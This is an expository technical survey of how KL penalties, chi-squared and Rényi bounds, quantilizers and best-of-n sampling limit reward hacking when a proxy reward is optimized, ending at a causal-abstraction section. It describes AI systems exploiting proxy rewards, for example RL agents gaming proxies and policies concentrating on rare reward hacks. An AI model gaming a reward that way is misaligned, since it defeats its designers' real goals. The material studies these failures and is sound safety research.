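A reward has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a small KL divergence then places no limit on the average reward. For any heavy-tailed reward distribution Q with a finite mean, there is a distribution P with an average as high as you like and KL(P||Q) as close to zero as you like (Theorem 1).

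The proof constructs such a P by choosing a threshold t and raising the probability that the reward exceeds it to c/t, while leaving the relative proportions above t and below t unchanged. Every outcome above the threshold has a reward above t, so the mean reward rises by at least about c. The KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), is at most about c/t times log(1/Q(r > t)). If the tail were exactly e^(−a·t), the log would be a·t and the bound would be c·a for every t. With a heavy tail, the log grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases.

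For example, suppose the reference produces a reward above t with probability t⁻³, for every t of at least 1. The reward then has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Rewards above t average 1.5t, so raising the probability of a reward above t to 10/t adds about 10/t × 1.5t = 15 to the mean.

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t, before and after | Rise in mean | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Chi-squared |
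|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ → 0.1 | 14.9 | 1.06 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² → 0.001 | 15.0 | 0.020 | 0.0010 | 0.001 | 0.00035 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ → 0.00001 | 15.0 | 0.00029 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0000035 | 100,000,000 |

At t = 10,000 the policy gains 15 for 0.02 nats. A sub-Gaussian reward with σ = 0.87 could have gained at most 0.17.

Reversing the KL doesn't help. The reference almost never produces responses with extreme rewards, so forward KL is even smaller than reverse KL. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence also go to zero. So does Wasserstein distance if no two responses are more than 1 apart, because it is then at most the total variation. Of the measures in the table, only chi-squared grows as the policy moves further into the tail.

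Theorem 1 concerns distributions of rewards, and Theorem 3 extends it to language models. Each token is added to the text so far, so the model's choices are the only source of randomness, and the reward depends only on the finished response. One can therefore construct a bad policy by multiplying the probability of every response with reward above t by one factor and the probability of every other response by another. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so by the chain rule, the KL divergence between the new and original models' response distributions equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions. Some language model implements the new policy, because any distribution over responses can be written as a sequence of next-token distributions.

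Theorem 2 shows that for a light-tailed quantity, a bounded KL allows only a bounded rise in the mean, and the rise goes to zero as the KL does. So if the true reward V has light tails and the proxy reward U has heavy ones, there are policies whose average proxy reward goes to infinity while their average true reward gets no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

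A larger β doesn't prevent this failure, because with a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every β and the penalized objective has no maximum. The theorems show only that the bad policies exist; which policy training finds depends on its dynamics. Kwa and colleagues think U and KL would more likely grow together, possibly along with V. They are more pessimistic about capping KL. They argue that once the average of U is very large, a policy at the cap gains more from making its rare reward hacks more extreme than from keeping its ordinary responses good.

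A model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its reward has a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed. The results still apply approximately if the tail looks heavy up to large enough rewards. They also suggest bounding the reward. If the designer clips rewards at 100 in the example, the policy at t = 10,000 gains only 0.1, and limiting total variation is enough to limit the damage. But clipping can create its own errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

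### Light tails are not enough

Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which V and X both have light tails and V has no upper limit. The average of V under the best policy then goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The theorem also requires V and X to be independent under the reference, a condition that Kwa and colleagues omit from the formal statement but acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

The reweighting formula shows why independence matters. Its factor exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so V rises exactly as if the designer had optimized the true reward. The error wastes some of the KL budget and does no other harm. (If V has an exponential tail, Z is infinite once β is small enough, so the limit makes sense only for lighter tails, such as a normal distribution's.)

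A proxy that is right on average can still fail under hard optimization. Suppose true quality V is standard normal, and the proxy's error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every level of true quality, and all the tails are light. But the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, because only mediocre responses have errors. Kwa and colleagues offer this as a counterexample and say the average of V approaches 0 under hard optimization. Direct calculation gives 1, but the counterexample still holds because V stops improving at a level that the reference policy exceeds 16% of the time.

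They explain the curves of Gao and colleagues by dependence between the proxy's errors and the gold reward. The gold reward should have kept rising if the errors were light-tailed and independent of it. It fell, so the responses that the proxy overrated were presumably also worse than average. A KL penalty does not distinguish such responses from good ones that are equally unlikely under the reference.

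Kwa and colleagues also consider an optimizer with no KL penalty, which samples from the reference and keeps only responses with U above a threshold t. If X is independent of V and has a much heavier tail, the average V of the kept responses falls back to the reference's average as t grows, because when U = X + V is very large, it is nearly always because X is very large while V is ordinary. If X has a light enough tail, the average V goes to infinity instead.

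This failure depends little on the choice of divergence. Selecting responses above a threshold restricts Q to a set, so its Rényi divergence is the same at every order, which is 27.6 nats for t = 10,000 in the example. Limiting another divergence can stop the optimizer from going that far into the tail, but it won't make the proxy better at identifying good responses.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

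Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and for Starling they also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but Llama is a more realistic reference model than a random string generator.

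Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored about 2.2, not much above ordinary text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. In these tests, even the best sequences scored too low and were too improbable for the heavy-tail strategy to work.

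But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and later attacks have done better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with token sequences that did not have to be readable. Under a KL penalty, the policy's rewards had a markedly heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The theorems concern rewards under the reference policy, not the trained one, but the result shows that optimization can find large errors missed by a sample of ordinary text whose rewards are light-tailed.

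### Bounding the shift with chi-squared

Subtracting the constant m from the reward does not change the difference between its two averages, so

E_P[r] − E_Q[r] = Σ Q(x) (P(x)/Q(x) − 1) (r(x) − m).

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-squares. Here these are the square root of χ²(P||Q) and the standard deviation of the reward under Q:

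|E_P[r] − E_Q[r]| ≤ √( Var_Q(r) × χ²(P||Q) ).

The bound holds whenever the reward has finite variance, so it covers many heavy-tailed rewards. In the t⁻³ example the variance is 0.75, and a chi-squared of 100 allows the mean reward to rise by at most 8.7. Limiting chi-squared also removes the incentive to go further into the tail. With a limit of 100, a policy can raise the probability of a reward above 100 to 0.01, which adds 1.5 to the mean. If it targets rewards above 10,000 instead, it can raise their probability only to 0.00001, which adds 0.15.

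The bound fails when the variance is infinite. Suppose the probability that the reward exceeds t is t^(−1.5), so the mean is 3 but the variance is infinite. A policy can raise the probability of exceeding 10⁸ from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁷ at a chi-squared of 0.01, and its mean reward rises by 30. Higher thresholds give larger gains at the same chi-squared, so catastrophic Goodhart returns. Rényi divergences of higher order give bounds for heavier tails. By Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy-Schwarz, order α requires the average of |r|^(α/(α−1)) to be finite. Order 4 is enough in this example, and order infinity requires only a finite mean. In practice the difficulty is knowing the tail, because any finite sample of rewards has a finite variance.

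Applying the same inequality to the error X shows that the true reward V rises by at least the rise in U minus √(Var_Q(X) × χ²(P||Q)). This bound holds even if V and X are dependent.

### Correlated proxies and the states an agent visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this floor into a theorem about reward hacking. They call U a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with V under the reference policy, and they say that hacking has occurred if optimizing U leaves V lower than it was under the reference. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition. With each reward measured in its own standard deviations under the reference, the theorem is

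rise in V ≥ (1/ρ) × ( rise in U − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ).

The proof applies the chi-squared bound to the part of U that V does not predict, which has variance 1 − ρ². With a correlation ρ of 0.9 and a chi-squared of 1, V must rise if U rises by more than 0.44 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3, that threshold is 0.95 standard deviations, and the most U can rise at that chi-squared is 1.

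Chi-squared here compares the policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. An RLHF penalty compares only the policies' action distributions in each state. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they differ when actions affect later states. In a simulation of blood glucose control, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions but moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee a floor on true reward in general. Kwa and colleagues note that applying KL to occupancy measures doesn't solve the heavy-tail problem either.

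Using the theorem requires knowing ρ, which means measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The theorem guarantees an improvement only when the right-hand side is positive, and optimization may not achieve that. Agents' occupancy measures also have no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and estimate the divergence from its output. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

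### Errors from too little data

A reward model can also be wrong because it was trained on too few examples. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study a reward model trained on n comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy. It is accurate on responses that the reference policy often produces and may be badly wrong on the rest. By the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument, its average error under a new policy is at most about √(1 + χ²) times its typical error under the reference policy, but KL gives no such bound.

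Their method replaces the KL penalty with β(½χ² + KL). The chi-squared term limits how much a faulty reward can raise a response's probability, and the KL term keeps every probability above zero, which the algebra behind direct preference optimization requires. The method changes that algorithm only by replacing the log of each probability ratio with the ratio plus its log, and by clipping extreme values. Under KL alone, the best policy can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times more likely, where R is the largest possible reward. The mixed penalty reduces this limit to about 1 + R/β. In the previous section's example of a faulty reward model, KL with β = 0.1 raised the harmful act's probability from 0.0001 to 0.69. The mixed penalty with the same β raises it to 0.0009.

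An example from Huang and colleagues shows how the mixed penalty helps when data is scarce. The reference policy gives a safe answer with a true reward of 0.5 half the time. It gives each of two rare answers 0.5% of the time, one excellent (reward 1) and one bad (reward 0), and otherwise gives a worthless answer. Its average reward is 0.255. With n = 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears, and the reward model may then mistake the bad one for the excellent one. If it does, the KL-penalized policy with β = 0.1 gives the bad answer 60% of the time and averages 0.20, which is worse than the reference. The mixed penalty gives the bad answer 3% of the time and averages 0.47.

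The comparison somewhat favors the mixed penalty, because it is stricter than KL at the same β. With the best β for each, KL reaches 0.42 and the mixed penalty 0.48. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that in some problems KL can't match the mixed penalty at any β.

The main theorem states that, with high probability, the trained policy's true reward falls short of any other policy π's by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is 1 + χ²(π||Q). The trained policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well. Guarantees for KL-based methods generally depend instead on whichever policy the data covers worst, among all those the model could represent.

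The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards are bounded, and that the model being trained can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty. The constant includes a factor of e^(2R), which Huang and colleagues attribute to the Bradley-Terry model. The best β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know, and choosing β without it weakens the bound to C/√n. If an excellent answer is rare in the data, the method will do little to make it more likely.

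### Rényi penalties under heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues replace KL with Rényi divergence of some order α above 1. The best policy under a limit on this divergence is usually proportional to

Q(y) × (r(y) − τ)^(1/(α − 1)) where r(y) is above a threshold τ, and zero elsewhere.

At order 2, a response's weight grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds τ, while under KL it grows exponentially with the reward. The slower growth limits the influence of extreme rewards, but the policy also gives zero probability to every response whose reward is below τ, including responses that are common under the reference policy.

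Their theorem assumes that the probability of a reward more than t from the reference's mean is at most 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ), for some scale K. A θ of 2 corresponds to normal tails, and anything below 1 is heavy, so KL can fail. For any policy at Rényi divergence D from the reference, the rise in mean reward is at most

K ( 2^(1/θ) (D + c)^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where c depends on α and θ. The proxy reward therefore can't go to infinity within a fixed budget.

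The theorem does not cover rewards with power-law tails, such as t⁻³, because these are heavier than any θ allows. The bound is also weak near the reference. With θ = ½ and order 2, it is at least 8.9K when D is zero, even though the policy then equals the reference and the actual rise is zero. The variance bound covers t⁻³ tails and is tighter near the reference, since it goes to zero with the divergence. Far from the reference, the variance bound is looser. Chi-squared equals e^D − 1 at order 2, so the variance bound grows exponentially in D, while the bound of Zhang and colleagues grows only as D².

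Both limit how much the measured reward can rise. Getting a lower bound on V means applying them to the error X, which requires assumptions about the error's tail. That tail is harder to observe than the proxy's.

### Guarantees for f-divergences in general

Wu and colleagues analyse RLHF in which people compare new responses throughout training. For a broad class of f-divergence penalties, they give an algorithm whose total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T. They give a second algorithm whose shortfall after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T once T is large. The class includes reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen-Shannon divergence and the mixture of chi-squared and KL. It excludes total variation and chi-squared on its own, because the best policy may then set some probabilities to zero, in which case the formula that the proofs rely on fails to hold.

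The rate is the same for every divergence in the class, but the constant in front of it differs. The constant includes a factor that is 1 for reverse KL, less than 1 for the chi-squared mixture and for the sum of the two KLs, and at least 1 for forward KL. This difference is a weaker argument for switching than it looks, because Wu and colleagues measure the shortfall against the best value of the penalized objective, and each divergence defines a different objective. A smaller constant means training approaches the optimum of its own objective faster, but that optimum may be better or worse.

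The guarantees also assume that the true reward is in the learner's finite set of candidates. Errors then come only from lack of data and disappear as people make more comparisons. If human judges consistently prefer confident wrong answers, no candidate that fits their choices is the true reward, and the log T guarantee describes convergence to what the judges prefer.

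## Quantilizers: a bound on probability ratios, not on KL

The guarantees in the previous section all depend on knowing something about the reward, such as how heavy its tails are or how well it correlates with the truth. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent whose guarantee holds however bad the proxy is. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, which might crash the market because its goal doesn't penalize that. A quantilizer would instead rank the trades a person might make by expected profit and pick one at random from the top fraction q.

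### The cost bound

Let Q be the reference distribution over actions and P the quantilizer's distribution. Sort the actions from best to worst by utility, and go down the list until their combined probability under Q reaches q. Then

P(a) = Q(a)/q for actions above the cutoff, and 0 for actions below it.

If the cutoff falls partway through one action's probability, that action gets the remaining probability. With q = 1, the quantilizer is the reference. As q shrinks, the quantilizer approaches a maximizer that can only take actions the reference sometimes takes.

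Now suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative and which the utility function leaves out. No action has a probability above Q(a)/q, so

E_P[c] = Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ Σ Q(a) c(a)/q = E_Q[c]/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the reference's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof doesn't use the utility function, so the bound holds even if that function is wrong. It also holds when the costs are unknown.

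Taylor also proved that a q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any policy P that satisfies E_P[c] ≤ E_Q[c]/q for every non-negative cost function c. If c is 1 for a single action a and 0 for all others, the bound becomes P(a) ≤ Q(a)/q. Requiring the bound for every cost function is therefore the same as capping the ratio P/Q at 1/q for every action. Under that cap, a policy maximizes expected utility by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. The resulting policy is a q-quantilizer.

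A quantilizer limits the Rényi divergence of order infinity, which is the log of the largest probability ratio, and the proof does not use KL.

### From KL to quantilizers by changing the order

Taylor, writing as jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, connected the two with a single objective. The agent maximizes

E_P[s] − γ D_α(P||Q),

where s is a score, γ is the weight on the penalty and D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α. At order 1 this is the familiar KL penalty, whose best policy reweights the reference exponentially by score. At order infinity the penalty depends only on the largest ratio. Whatever ratio the agent settles on, the best policy with that ratio is a quantilizer, so the optimum is a quantilizer whose q depends on γ, Q and s.

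Zhang and colleagues' formula for the orders in between, which has an exponent of 1/(α − 1), shows how one turns into the other. Suppose two actions are equally common under the reference, but one exceeds the formula's threshold by 1,000 times as much as the other. At order 2, that action is 1,000 times as likely as the other. At order 11 it is only twice as likely, and as the order goes to infinity the two become equally likely. Orders below 1 lack even the protection that KL gives. A reply to Taylor's post points out that at order 0 an agent can put nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring action and spread the rest over everything else without penalty.

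High orders are hard to use in training. Taylor suggested estimating the order-infinity penalty from the largest ratio in a batch of samples from P. But if P takes some dangerous action once in a thousand tries, a batch of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Otherwise, the estimate misses the ratio that matters. The KL estimate also misses it in those batches, but averaging the KL estimate over many batches gives the correct value.

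### How much a KL limit allows

If the reference causes a catastrophe with probability one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer causes it with probability at most one in 100,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

Other policies with the same KL can do far worse. The cheapest way to make the catastrophe more likely is to raise its probability to p and scale everything else down evenly. Setting

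p ln(p/10⁻⁶) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − 10⁻⁶)) = 2.3

gives p ≈ 0.20. This policy causes the catastrophe a fifth of the time, 20,000 times as often as the quantilizer can. KL misses the difference because it averages the log-ratio. For the quantilizer the log-ratio is 2.3 for every action it takes. For the other policy it is 12.2 a fifth of the time and −0.23 the rest of the time, which also averages 2.3.

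The same comparison works for the other measures.

| Measure | The 0.1-quantilizer's value | Highest catastrophe probability at that value |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Infinite | No limit |
| Total variation | 0.9 | 90% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.53 | 90% |
| Reverse KL | 2.3 | 20% |
| Chi-squared | 9 | 0.3% |
| Rényi, order 10 | 2.3 | 0.003% |
| Rényi, order infinity | 2.3 | 0.001% |

Forward KL is infinite because the quantilizer assigns zero probability to 90% of the reference's actions. Capping forward KL at 2.3 nats instead would still allow a 90% probability of catastrophe.

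Making the catastrophe rarer under the reference distribution does little to lower its maximum probability under a KL constraint. If its reference probability is one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the quantilizer's limit falls by the same factor of a million, to one in 100 billion, but the limit under 2.3 nats of KL falls only from 20% to 9.5%.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, found the same contrast when trying to stop models from reproducing copyrighted work. They compare a model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work. If the largest ratio of the model's probabilities to the safe model's is at most 2ᵏ, the model's chance of copying is at most 2ᵏ times the safe model's chance, which should be tiny for a long text. They get a similar bound from KL only if the log-ratio stays close to its average, and they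 have to add the probability δ that it doesn't. In the catastrophe example, δ is at least 0.2 unless "close" includes values five times the average, so the bound doesn't help.

The cap lowers the proxy score a policy can reach. If the proxy is normally distributed under the reference, a 0.1-quantilizer raises its average by 1.75 standard deviations, while the best policy with the same KL raises it by 2.15. The gap can be much larger when success is rare. jessicata imagines an AI that can solve a Sudoku puzzle but not in the way a human would, and whose reference is its own attempt at imitating a human. The reference almost never gets the answer, so neither does a quantilizer. If the reference succeeds one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer succeeds at most one time in 100,000, while an agent with the same KL limit can reach 20%. The cap restricts unlikely successes as much as unlikely disasters.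 A KL-limited agent could solve the puzzle, but possibly by a method no human would use.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It also caps the probability ratio, at n, because a response y can be kept only if it is drawn, and the probability of that is at most nQ(y). Best-of-10 therefore has the same cost guarantee as a 0.1-quantilizer.

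Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each response, assuming no two have the same reward:

P(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

where F(y) is the reference's probability of a reward no higher than y's, and F⁻(y) is its probability of a strictly lower one. Researchers had commonly treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the KL between best-of-n and the reference. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. If the reference has just two equally likely responses, the KL can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. For long responses the formula is usually fine. They show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest response, so with n = 10 and δ at one in a million it is below 0.0002 nats.

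For n = 10, the KL bound for best-of-n is 1.4 nats, below the quantilizer's 2.3, even though both cap the probability ratio at 10. Mroueh extends the bound to other divergences. Best-of-10 has a total variation of at most 0.70 and a chi-squared divergence of at most 4.3, compared with 0.9 and 9 for the quantilizer. As the order goes to infinity, the Rényi bound tends to log n, the logarithm of the cap on the ratio.

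Best-of-10 stays closer to the reference on average because it keeps a mediocre response when all ten draws are mediocre. If proxy scores are normally distributed, it raises the average score by 1.54 standard deviations, less than the quantilizer's 1.75, as the optimality theorem implies. But it is easier to run because it doesn't require estimating where the top 10% begins.

A cap of n gives little protection when n is large and errors are common. If the reference makes some mistake 1% of the time and the reward model always scores it highest, best-of-75 makes the mistake 53% of the time. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports this kind of failure in models that turn images and instructions into actions. As n grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high. With n fixed at 75, choosing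 randomly but giving higher-scoring candidates better odds, instead of always taking the top one, helped only modestly. No single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest violations for every type of scoring error. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) instead uses rejection sampling to apply a chi-squared penalty, which brings the idea behind Huang and colleagues' training method to a model that is already trained.

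### Costs that can be negative

The cost bound fails if c(a) can be negative, meaning that some actions have benefits the utility function leaves out. Suppose 90% of the reference's actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 10% have a hidden cost of 9. The reference's expected hidden cost is then 0. If the utility function ranks the costly actions highest, a 0.1-quantilizer always takes one of them, at a hidden cost of 9.

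Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what survives. The true reward V is the proxy U plus a hidden reward I, and the average of I under the reference is at least −k. If I is never above some c ≥ 0, then

E_P[V] ≥ E_P[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

Setting c = 0 gives Taylor's case, where hidden effects can only be harmful. In the example, k = 0 and c = 1, so the hidden loss can be as large as 9, and it is 9.

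If the hidden reward has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy or imitating the reference, depending on the numbers, and never from quantilizing. If the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than the reference does and another less often. An adversary can give the first action a huge negative hidden reward and the second a huge positive one, so that they cancel on average under the reference but not under the new policy.

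It is unclear how realistic Taylor's case is. *When to use quantilization* argues that a fully autonomous agent's actions could do astronomical good or harm, so only imitation is safe for such an agent. Quantilization might suit narrower tasks if doing somewhat better than a human is enough, the designer has put everything important into either the utility function or the demonstrations, and the agent does not make large unseen benefits rarer. The post leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

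### Disasters in the reference

Taylor's bound is relative to the reference, so it allows more harm when the reference is more harmful. If the people whose actions make up the reference cause some disaster one time in a thousand, a 0.001-quantilizer can cause it every time. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Human actions may have huge long-run consequences, good and bad, that roughly cancel on average. A quantilizer can keep the bad consequences and lose the good ones, which is another case of the negative-cost problem.

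Choosing q therefore requires some idea of how much harm the reference does. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) estimates this from data. It starts with a safe policy and an optimized one, and caps the probability ratio between the deployed policy and the safe one. The user sets an acceptable expected loss. The method then reweights the safe policy's past actions to estimate the loss at each possible cap, and looks for the loosest cap at which that estimate, plus a safety margin, stays acceptable for every candidate it has evaluated. Rejection sampling enforces the cap at deployment, so the method needs no retraining. In one experiment, on designing biological molecules, a moderate cap improved performance because the system wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible designs.

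This replaces a guess about q with a measurement, which helps with harms that show up in the data, such as false claims in medical answers. But a thousand past actions will almost certainly not include a one-in-a-million accident.

### Repeated decisions

If an agent quantilizes each of T decisions separately, the probability ratio for the whole sequence can reach q^(−T). With q = 0.1, six decisions can raise a sequence's probability from one in a million to 1.

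Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference chooses each with probability 1/2. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million trades it runs the result as a program. An agent that at most doubles the probability of each trade can still produce any million-bit program, including a catastrophic one that the reference would produce with probability 2^(−1,000,000).

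Quantilizing the whole sequence restores the bound but lowers performance. Suppose an agent twice picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, with a uniform reference. Taking the top eighth each time earns 1.88 on average, but makes some pairs of choices 64 times as likely as under the reference. Taking the top eighth of all pairs earns 1.67 on average and makes no pair more than 8 times as likely. Over thousands of decisions, the second approach leaves very little room to improve on the reference.

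If the total cost is just the sum of the costs of separate, unconnected decisions, the agent can quantilize each decision and still keep its total expected cost within 1/q times the reference's. Vanessa Kosoy generalized this idea in 2018 to Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and its actions affect where it goes next. Each state has a known reward R and an unknown, non-negative penalty. The penalty averages at most 1 under the reference policy. What is the worst it could be? The adversary's best move is to put it all on the state that the new policy visits most disproportionately, so the agent maximizes

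E[R] − η × (the largest ratio of visits to any state under the new policy and the reference),

where visits are discounted over time and η sets how much the penalty matters. Kosoy calls the resulting policy "quantilal". Like the chi-squared method of Laidlaw and colleagues, it compares how often policies visit states, so it would catch their drifting insulin policy.

A quantilal policy generally isn't a random draw from a top fraction, because the agent can't visit states in arbitrary proportions. With geometric discounting, the policy can still depend on the current state alone. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* shows how to find one with a linear program whose variables are the discounted frequencies of each state and action. One constraint makes these frequencies consistent with the environment's transitions, and another excludes states that the reference never visits. The program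 can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

This doesn't help with the trading program, because the harm depends on the entire record of trades. The state would have to include that record, and there are 2^1,000,000 possible records. The method also assumes that the designer knows how actions lead to states.

### Experiments

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested quantilization in a small grid world. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, got stuck on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent observed about the same reward as Q-learning but had a much higher true reward, with much more variance. Adding goal tiles helped the quantilizing agent a lot but didn't help Q-learning. This is as expected if the quantilizing agent picks at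 random among tiles that look good, since the corrupt tile is one of two such tiles when there is one goal tile and one of five when there are four.

Carey tried three harder tasks, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Reaching the goal quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 |
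| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained each quantilizer to imitate the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

Reinforcement learning gamed the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers got higher true reward each time. The 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation in Hopper, but larger values of q made little difference there. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theorem covered only Video Pinball, since no other task restricted the hidden reward to negative values.

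Carey notes that the agents had only samples from the reference and approximated a true quantilizer. They probably also had too little data, because the top 1% is 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. A network trained on four demonstrations can do things that no demonstrator did, and then the ratio cap no longer holds. None of the baselines used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so the results don't show whether a cap on ratios works better than a cap on KL.

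### Is RLHF with a KL penalty a kind of quantilization?

Quantilization and the KL penalty both aim to improve on a trusted distribution without going far from it, and Taylor's objective puts them in one family. But quantilization's cost guarantee relies on a bound on the Rényi divergence of order infinity, and RLHF uses order 1, which is KL. The KL penalty therefore doesn't carry the same guarantee, although some writers on alignment describe it as a more elegant form of quantilization that the field adopted by accident, to stop models from producing gibberish.

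RLHF has a weak version of the guarantee if the reward is bounded, because a reward range of R caps the optimal policy's probability ratio at exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe could still rise to about 2%. Capping the ratio at 10 requires a β of at least 0.43R. Reward models usually have no upper limit, and without one there is no guarantee. Best-of-n is much closer to quantilization because its cap holds for any reward model.

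A commenter on *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It keeps the text natural, but the model can still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead to blatant reward hacking. The commenter offers this as an intuition, and the arithmetic makes it plausible. Raising the probability of a decision to cheat from 1% to 99% adds 4.5 nats of KL divergence, while changing a model's style by 0.02 nats per token adds 20 nats over a thousand tokens. A KL limit loose enough for an ordinary change of style therefore also allows a switch to cheating. Capping the probability ratio at ten would limit the probability of cheating to 10%, but it would also rule out most changes of style.

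Any protection from either method also depends on keeping the same reference. If a developer trains in rounds and measures each round only against the previous round's model, the ratios multiply. Six rounds, each with a tenfold cap, allow a millionfold increase, just as six separate decisions do.

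## Causal models: why small KL errors do not add up

Capping the probability ratio at each step limits the total change over a series of steps, but capping KL at each step does not, because KL violates the triangle inequality. The consequences are easiest to see in research on causal models, where people simplify a model in steps and want to know how far the last version is from the first.

A causal model consists of variables, each with a mechanism that gives its probabilities given the values of its direct causes. In a model of a room, the settings of two air conditioners might cause the temperature reading. An intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, give the example of someone who tapes the thermometer's needle in place. You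 can normally infer something about the air conditioners from a high reading, but not when the needle is taped.

Anyone who simplifies a causal model by merging variables, dropping them or deleting a causal link has to specify what an intervention in the simple model means in the detailed one. For example, if a medical model replaces two kinds of cholesterol with their total, many diets could "raise total cholesterol", with different effects. Rischel and Weichwald ask the modeller to give each diet a probability. The abstraction error is the gap between the simple model's prediction and the detailed model's prediction after it is translated into the simple model's variables.

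Nobody has a perfect model of a real system such as a climate or a brain, so people judge a simplified model against the best one they have. If M′ has already replaced a more detailed model M, someone who simplifies M′ to M″ will probably check M″ only against M′. That check indicates how well M″ approximates M only if the error from M to M″ has a useful bound in terms of the errors of the two steps, such as their sum. Rischel and Weichwald call this property compositionality.

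### Two small errors and a large one

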